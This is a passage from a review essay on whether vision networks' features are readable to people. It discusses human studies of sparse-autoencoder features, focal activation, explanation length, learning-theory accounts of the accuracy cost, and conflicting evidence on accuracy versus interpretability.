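*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine networks this way. Units were no easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on more images, and changing the architecture or the training method didn't help either.

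The test's weakness is that people can solve it by elimination. In one trial that Colin and colleagues reproduce, the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn, so a participant can rule out one of the new images without knowing what the unit does detect.

To measure how much elimination affects the scores, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on units from ResNet-50 and 53.6% on units from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Elimination therefore inflates the scores, and by different amounts for different networks.

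In the original test, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's own baseline, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for ViT-B/32, and conclude that the order reverses. But ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 46, so both gained a little under 60% of what was possible. It is safer to conclude that the test doesn't distinguish between these two networks.

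The earlier tests also examined single units, which puts a network at a disadvantage if it spreads its features over several units. Klindt and colleagues looked for directions across many units and found that the images that most strongly activated a direction were more alike than those that most strongly activated a single unit. But their similarity measure matched people's choices only moderately well, and only in a network's early layers. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) used a better measure and found no systematic difference in interpretability between a layer's own units and the entries of two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

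### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which participants cannot rule out a wrong answer, and compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on class labels. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on very large image collections to serve many purposes. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone.

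The features are entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, with a separate dictionary for each network. To choose comparable features, Colin and colleagues took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories in ImageNet. For every photograph and network, they selected the three features that contributed most to a linear classifier's answer. This gave 1,677 trials per network, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features depending on the network.

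Participants saw a synthetic picture generated to activate the feature, the nine photographs that activated it most, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that repeatedly covers random parts of a photograph and records how strongly the feature still responds. Some participants then clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. Others described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed checks on attention and understanding.

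Scoring a click takes some care, because a feature that responds almost everywhere is easy to hit. Let *p* be the share of the new photograph's pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click. Let *p*₀ be the same share for a pixel with the heatmap's average value. The score is

*s* = 0.5 × *p* / *p*₀ if *p* is less than *p*₀

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀) otherwise

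A click where the feature's activity is average scores 0.5, and a click where it is highest scores 1. Suppose a feature responds in one small spot, so that 90% of the pixels are below average. A click at the 95th percentile then scores 0.75. If the feature is diffuse, with half its pixels below average, a click at the same percentile scores 0.95.

Someone who clicks at random reaches every percentile equally often and scores 0.75 − 0.5*p*₀ on average. For the diffuse feature this is 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level, but for the concentrated one it is only 0.3. The scale therefore puts concentrated features at a disadvantage, so it cannot explain why they scored higher.

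The study scores the descriptions on plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well CLIP matches a description to small crops around the feature's strongest responses, with chance at about 0.19. Agreement is how similar people's descriptions of the same feature are. The table gives typical scores, with the click scores (localizability) multiplied by 100. The second column gives scores for the same clicks measured against heatmaps from another method, HSIC.

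| Network | Localizability | With HSIC heatmaps | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

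All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Although the tasks are very different, the measures ranked the networks similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.84, so the result is unlikely to be an artifact of clicking or wording.

The size of the gap is less certain. With HSIC heatmaps, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S drops below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP do badly with either method. The evidence that a model's features are hard to locate is therefore strong for DINOv2 and SigLIP, but much weaker for DINOv3 and CLIP.

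Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though they were worst at locating its features and agreed least about them. A designer who only asks users whether an explanation feels clear could therefore easily choose the wrong network.

### Focal responses

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the networks that go with readable features. The best candidate was how concentrated a feature's heatmap is, or focal activation. They measure it with a formula by the statistician Patrik Hoyer:

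*H* = (√*n* − Σ|*x*ᵢ| / √(Σ*x*ᵢ²)) / (√*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of pixels and *x*ᵢ is the heatmap's value at pixel *i*. With four pixels, √*n* is 2. If all four have the value 1, the sum is 4 and the root of the summed squares is 2, so *H* = (2 − 2) / 1 = 0. If two have the value 1 and the others 0, the sum is 2 and the root is 1.41, so *H* is 0.59. If one has the value 1 and the others 0, the sum and the root are both 1, so *H* is 1.

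*H* does not depend on where the active pixels are. Two active pixels score 0.59 whether they are neighbours or in opposite corners. Colin and colleagues therefore also measured how well the heatmaps compress as image files, since connected regions compress better than scattered specks. More compressible heatmaps had higher agreement between descriptions, but compressibility did not correlate significantly with localizability or plausibility.

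Across the six networks, the average *H* correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The paper calls these rank correlations, but six distinct ranks can't give 0.91 or 0.99, so they are probably ordinary Pearson correlations. People have an obvious object or part to look at when a response is concentrated, but they have to guess what several large regions have in common when it is diffuse.

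These correlations are strong, but they come from only six data points. The paper reports 33 correlations, one for each pairing of eleven properties with three measures of readability. We would expect one or two to be significant at the 5% level by chance. After the standard correction for 33 tests, only the 0.99 correlation for plausibility remains significant.

Localizability also has a more specific problem, because both sides of the comparison depend on the same kind of heatmap. If RISE produces blurry maps for some network, those maps will have a low *H* and will also be a poor standard for scoring clicks. Agreement between descriptions is less affected because it is scored only on the words, although the people who wrote them had seen the heatmaps. The correlation for description agreement, 0.82, is only just significant.

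The finding does not show that people benefit when each feature depends only on a small patch of the image, as BagNets guarantee. RISE gives some evidence about what a feature depends on, since it covers parts of the photograph. But it averages over random covers on nine photographs, and the effect of changing one particular distant patch could easily vanish in the average. All six networks are vision transformers, so none of their features has a small receptive field. A direct test would compare how well people understand a BagNet's features with how well they understand an unrestricted network's, at the same *H*.

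DINOv3 is the best hint that designers can influence focal activation. Colin and colleagues write that its training explicitly promotes local features, and its localizability is almost 9 points higher than DINOv2's. But the two networks also differ in other ways, including the size of the patches they cut images into. To isolate the cause, someone would have to train the same network with and without the local objective and test both on people. Colin and colleagues think such objectives can partly close the gap in readability, but they leave open whether this would make the networks less capable.

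Networks that grouped things as people do at a coarse level also tended to have more readable features. Most people, for example, judge a buffalo to be more like a spider than like grass, because buffalo and spiders are both animals. How well a network matched such judgments in a large collection called THINGS correlated with readability at about 0.85. In a second collection, the correlation was in the same direction but not significant. Matching people's judgments of fine differences, such as those between two butterfly species, had no clear relationship with readability. With only six networks, focal activation and coarse grouping may simply occur together, and the data can't show which one helps.

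Sparsity is much easier to measure than any of this. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparsity and other standard measures of sparse autoencoders can stand in for readability. They had one program caption every patch of an image. A language model read the captions and a feature's activations for five images and guessed what the feature responds to. A language model then used that guess to predict the feature's activations on ten more images, five of which activated it strongly. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, and Chiaburu and colleagues checked it in a study with people. The standard measures, including the number of active features and reconstruction quality, did not correlate with this score or with each other.

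Colin and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. The autoencoders for ViT-S and ViT-B both reconstructed 71% to 72% of the variance in their networks' features, but people were noticeably better at locating ViT-B's features.

### How many items people can use

In both of Colin and colleagues' tasks, people studied one feature at a time. A decision usually involves several, which makes a reader more likely to misunderstand at least one. If a reader has an 80% chance of understanding each feature, and the features are independent, the chance of understanding all of them is 33% for a decision with five features (0.8⁵) and 7% for one with twelve.

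Designers who limit the number of items usually appeal to research on memory. Rudin cites two psychology papers for her limit of seven items, give or take two. That number comes from the 1956 paper, while the 2010 paper has "the magical mystery four" in its title. Both concern how much people can hold in mind at once. These limits may be too strict for a classifier's explanation, because readers can look back at the list. But readers also have to check each item against the image, which takes effort that a memory test doesn't measure.

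Research on concept explanations also points towards short lists. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) studied what people can handle in such explanations. Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025) cite that work in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability Can Boost Its Interpretability* as evidence that people can't process large numbers of concepts. This is a reason not to show all the scores of a model with thousands of concepts, even if every name is accurate.

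Explanations can also be too short. Shen and colleagues avoid explanations with a single concept, which they consider confusing. Chiaburu and colleagues cite recent work in which explanations that left out too much reduced people's trust as much as overly complicated ones. The ophthalmologists who worked faster with a sparse BagNet saw up to twelve marked patches, more than the memory research would support. But the study didn't vary the number of patches, so five might have worked better or worse.

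The limit also applies differently to the items in one decision and to the whole set a reader has to learn. A regular user of the SLDD-Model has to learn all 50 of its features but doesn't have to keep them all in mind at once, and features in a small pool tend to have several meanings each. A representation can therefore become harder to read even if each decision gets shorter or the pool gets smaller.

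### What learning theory says about the cost

As earlier sections show, readable models are often somewhat less accurate than ordinary ones, but several were just as accurate or better. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020), Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy explain how both can happen. They leave interpretability undefined, assuming only that someone can say whether each possible classifier is readable, and ask how restricting training to the readable ones affects the error.

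The error of a trained classifier has two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error of the best classifier in the allowed set. The estimation error is the extra error from training on a limited number of examples, which may produce a worse classifier that happens to fit them.

The readable classifiers are a subset of the full set, so the best readable one can't be more accurate than the best one overall. Restricting the choice to readable classifiers therefore never lowers the approximation error, but it can lower the estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer chances to fit the examples by luck.

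For classifiers with two possible answers, the theory gives a limit on the estimation error. If training picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes on *m* examples, then with probability 1 − *δ* the estimation error is at most a constant times

√((*V* + log(1/*δ*)) / *m*)

*V* is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. A subset of these classifiers never has a larger *V* than the full set. When *V* dominates, quadrupling the number of examples halves the limit.

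The table shows how the balance can tip. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | All classifiers | Readable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 5% | 7% |
| Estimation error, few examples | 8% | 3% |
| Total error, few examples | 13% | 10% |
| Estimation error, many examples | 1% | 0.5% |
| Total error, many examples | 6% | 7.5% |

Restricting a classifier to readable representations helps when there are few training examples, because it prevents overfitting. The restriction lowers accuracy by 1.5 points when there are many examples, since there is then little overfitting to prevent. It would not lower accuracy in either case if the best readable classifier were as accurate as the best classifier overall.

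The benefit is not guaranteed even with few examples. The formula gives a worst-case upper bound on the estimation error, and the actual error may be far lower. When a set contains a classifier that makes almost no mistakes, its estimation error can shrink much faster, in proportion to 1/*m* rather than 1/√*m*. A full set that contains such a classifier may therefore need fewer examples than a readable subset that doesn't, although the full set offers far more ways to overfit.

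Readability can also make training computationally harder. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold. For instance, a bird might belong to a species if it has either a red eye and a black tail, or a white wing bar and no crest, or a yellow bill. Such a rule is easy to read, but, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient method can always find it from examples.

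The problem becomes manageable if the answer can take another form. Any such rule is equivalent to a long list of statements of the type "this or this or this", all of which must be true. Unlike the original rule, this list is easy to learn, but it is too long for people to read. For *n* attributes there are (2*n*)³ possible statements, or about 11 million with the 112 attributes in CUB.

This analysis explains why accuracy can move either way, but it can't predict by how much for a given image classifier. For deep networks, *V* is so large that the formula gives no useful number. The theory also assumes that new images come from the same source as the training images, so it doesn't cover the gains that some sparse and masked models achieved on images with misleading backgrounds. It also requires that the set of readable classifiers not depend on the training examples, but ProtoPNet's set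 does, because its prototypes have to be patches of training photographs. Dziugaite and colleagues do not settle that case.

### Rudin's argument against a necessary trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her main argument concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models that predict a given dataset nearly as well as the best one. Because data are limited, many different models usually fit about equally well. If the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model. In the terms of Dziugaite and colleagues, she expects the increase in approximation error to be small.

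Her strongest evidence comes from data tables with meaningful columns. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict re-arrest, uses more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

She also argues that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss the main benefit of a readable model. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Because the team could read the models, they found mistakes in the data and in their own assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. On this view, a small loss on a benchmark may be worth accepting even if only accuracy matters.

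Both arguments are weaker for images, where Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages. Many deep networks classify photographs about equally well, so the Rashomon set may well be large, but it may not include a network that people can read. Her example of a readable image classifier, ProtoPNet, was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks, but people who saw its explanations still believed about half of its wrong answers. Accurate models that meet a designer's definition of readability clearly exist, but it is harder to build an accurate model that people can use. Readable models can still help designers find mistakes in image data. For example, a designer who sees from a BagNet that fingers served as evidence for a fish can collect better photographs.

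### Do better classifiers have more readable features?

Studies contradict each other on whether ordinary networks, not modified for readability, become more or less readable as they get more accurate.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between readability and performance on ImageNet or two other visual tasks. They conclude that readability and accuracy are unrelated. But with six networks, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 in size to be significant. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were −0.48 for localizability, −0.60 for plausibility and −0.48 for agreement, which are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong negative one.

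Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found a negative relationship in a much larger sample. They replaced the participants in the two-image test with a program that compares images using DreamSim, a similarity measure fitted to people's judgments. For each of the two new images, the program calculates

Δ = average similarity to the strongly activating images − average similarity to the weakly activating ones

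The larger the right image's Δ is relative to the wrong image's, the higher the program's probability of choosing correctly. A unit's score is this probability averaged over 20 trials. For single units, the score correlated at 0.80 with people's results, and the noise in those results made about 0.82 the highest correlation possible. The researchers also used the score to pick units that people should find especially easy or hard, and results from 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

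They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The correlation between a network's average score and its ImageNet accuracy was between −0.5 and −0.6, close to Colin and colleagues' figures. While a ResNet-50 was training, its units scored highest, at about 0.93, after the first pass through the images, and became less readable as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that networks first learn simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replace them with more complex ones.

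The program is also given the weakly activating images, so it can presumably exploit the same shortcut as people. If elimination works better for some networks' units than for others', the test itself could produce part of the trend. Colin and colleagues' tasks don't have that flaw, and their correlations have the same sign, but six networks are too few to confirm the trend.

Shen and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that readability and accuracy rise together. They measure readability by how much accuracy a network keeps when its features are translated into concepts. The procedure has four steps:

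1. Collect a library of concepts. In one version these are phrases from a language model, 4,751 for ImageNet. In others they are patches of photographs or groups of similar patches.
2. Compute how strongly each concept is present in the network's features for an image.
3. Set a share *s* of these concept scores to zero, starting with the weakest.
4. Train a linear classifier on the remaining scores and divide its accuracy by the accuracy of a classifier that uses the original features.

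The result of the last step is the accuracy retention rate, ARR. For the large transformer ViT-L, for example, the concepts gave 86.85% and the original features 87.99%, so ARR was 98.7%. The final score is the area under the curve as *s* goes from 0 to 1:

score = ∫ ARR(*s*) d*s*

Across 14 networks and four kinds of concept library, more accurate networks tended to score higher, especially among networks of the same family. On birds, the score rose steadily from 0.695 for ResNet-18 to 0.780 for ResNet-152, while accuracy rose from 63.4% to 68.0%.

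This measures whether a network's features keep their useful information when translated into concepts, not whether people understand the translation. Most of the score comes from explanations too long for anyone to read. With 4,751 concepts, *s* = 0.99 still leaves 48, so explanations with 48 or more concepts cover 99% of the range of *s*, while those with five or fewer cover about a thousandth.

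Some of Shen and colleagues' checks suggest that meaningful concepts have little to do with the trend. When they removed the strongest concepts first, the scores fell to between 0.28 and 0.35, but the more accurate ResNets still scored higher. Networks at the start of training also got high scores, because they had hardly any accuracy to lose. The trend may largely show that more accurate classifiers have features that withstand compression better.

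The two studies disagree about similar networks. Shen and colleagues gave CLIP a higher score on birds than an ordinary ViT-B, 0.808 against 0.764, whereas people in the other study found ViT-B's features easier to locate and describe. The other bird experiments used text concepts that CLIP had matched to the training images. If this one did too, the comparison may favour CLIP. Both results could also be right. It may be possible to reconstruct "red eye" or "long bill" by combining small contributions from many of CLIP's features, even though the individual features are hard to interpret.

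Shen and colleagues also report that training for readability makes networks more accurate. They trained existing networks further with an added classifier that had to work from a sparse set of 200 learned directions. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.7% to 77.4%, and three newer networks gained half a percentage point or less. In a shorter run, apparently with the same ResNet-50, accuracy rose to 76.6% with the added classifier but no sparsity, and to 77.1% when a tenth of the directions were set to zero. More than half of the gain in that run came from the additional training or the added classifier rather than from sparsity. The learned directions have no names, and no one tested whether people could interpret them.

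The choice of networks may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Shen and colleagues found their clearest trend among networks of the same design and different sizes, while Colin and colleagues mostly compared networks of one size trained in different ways. In their only pair that differed mainly in size, ViT-S and ViT-B, the larger network did better on localizability and agreement and about equally well on plausibility. One pair is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that extra capacity can make features easier to read while some kinds of training make them harder. Having people evaluate several sizes of DINOv3 or CLIP would test this idea.
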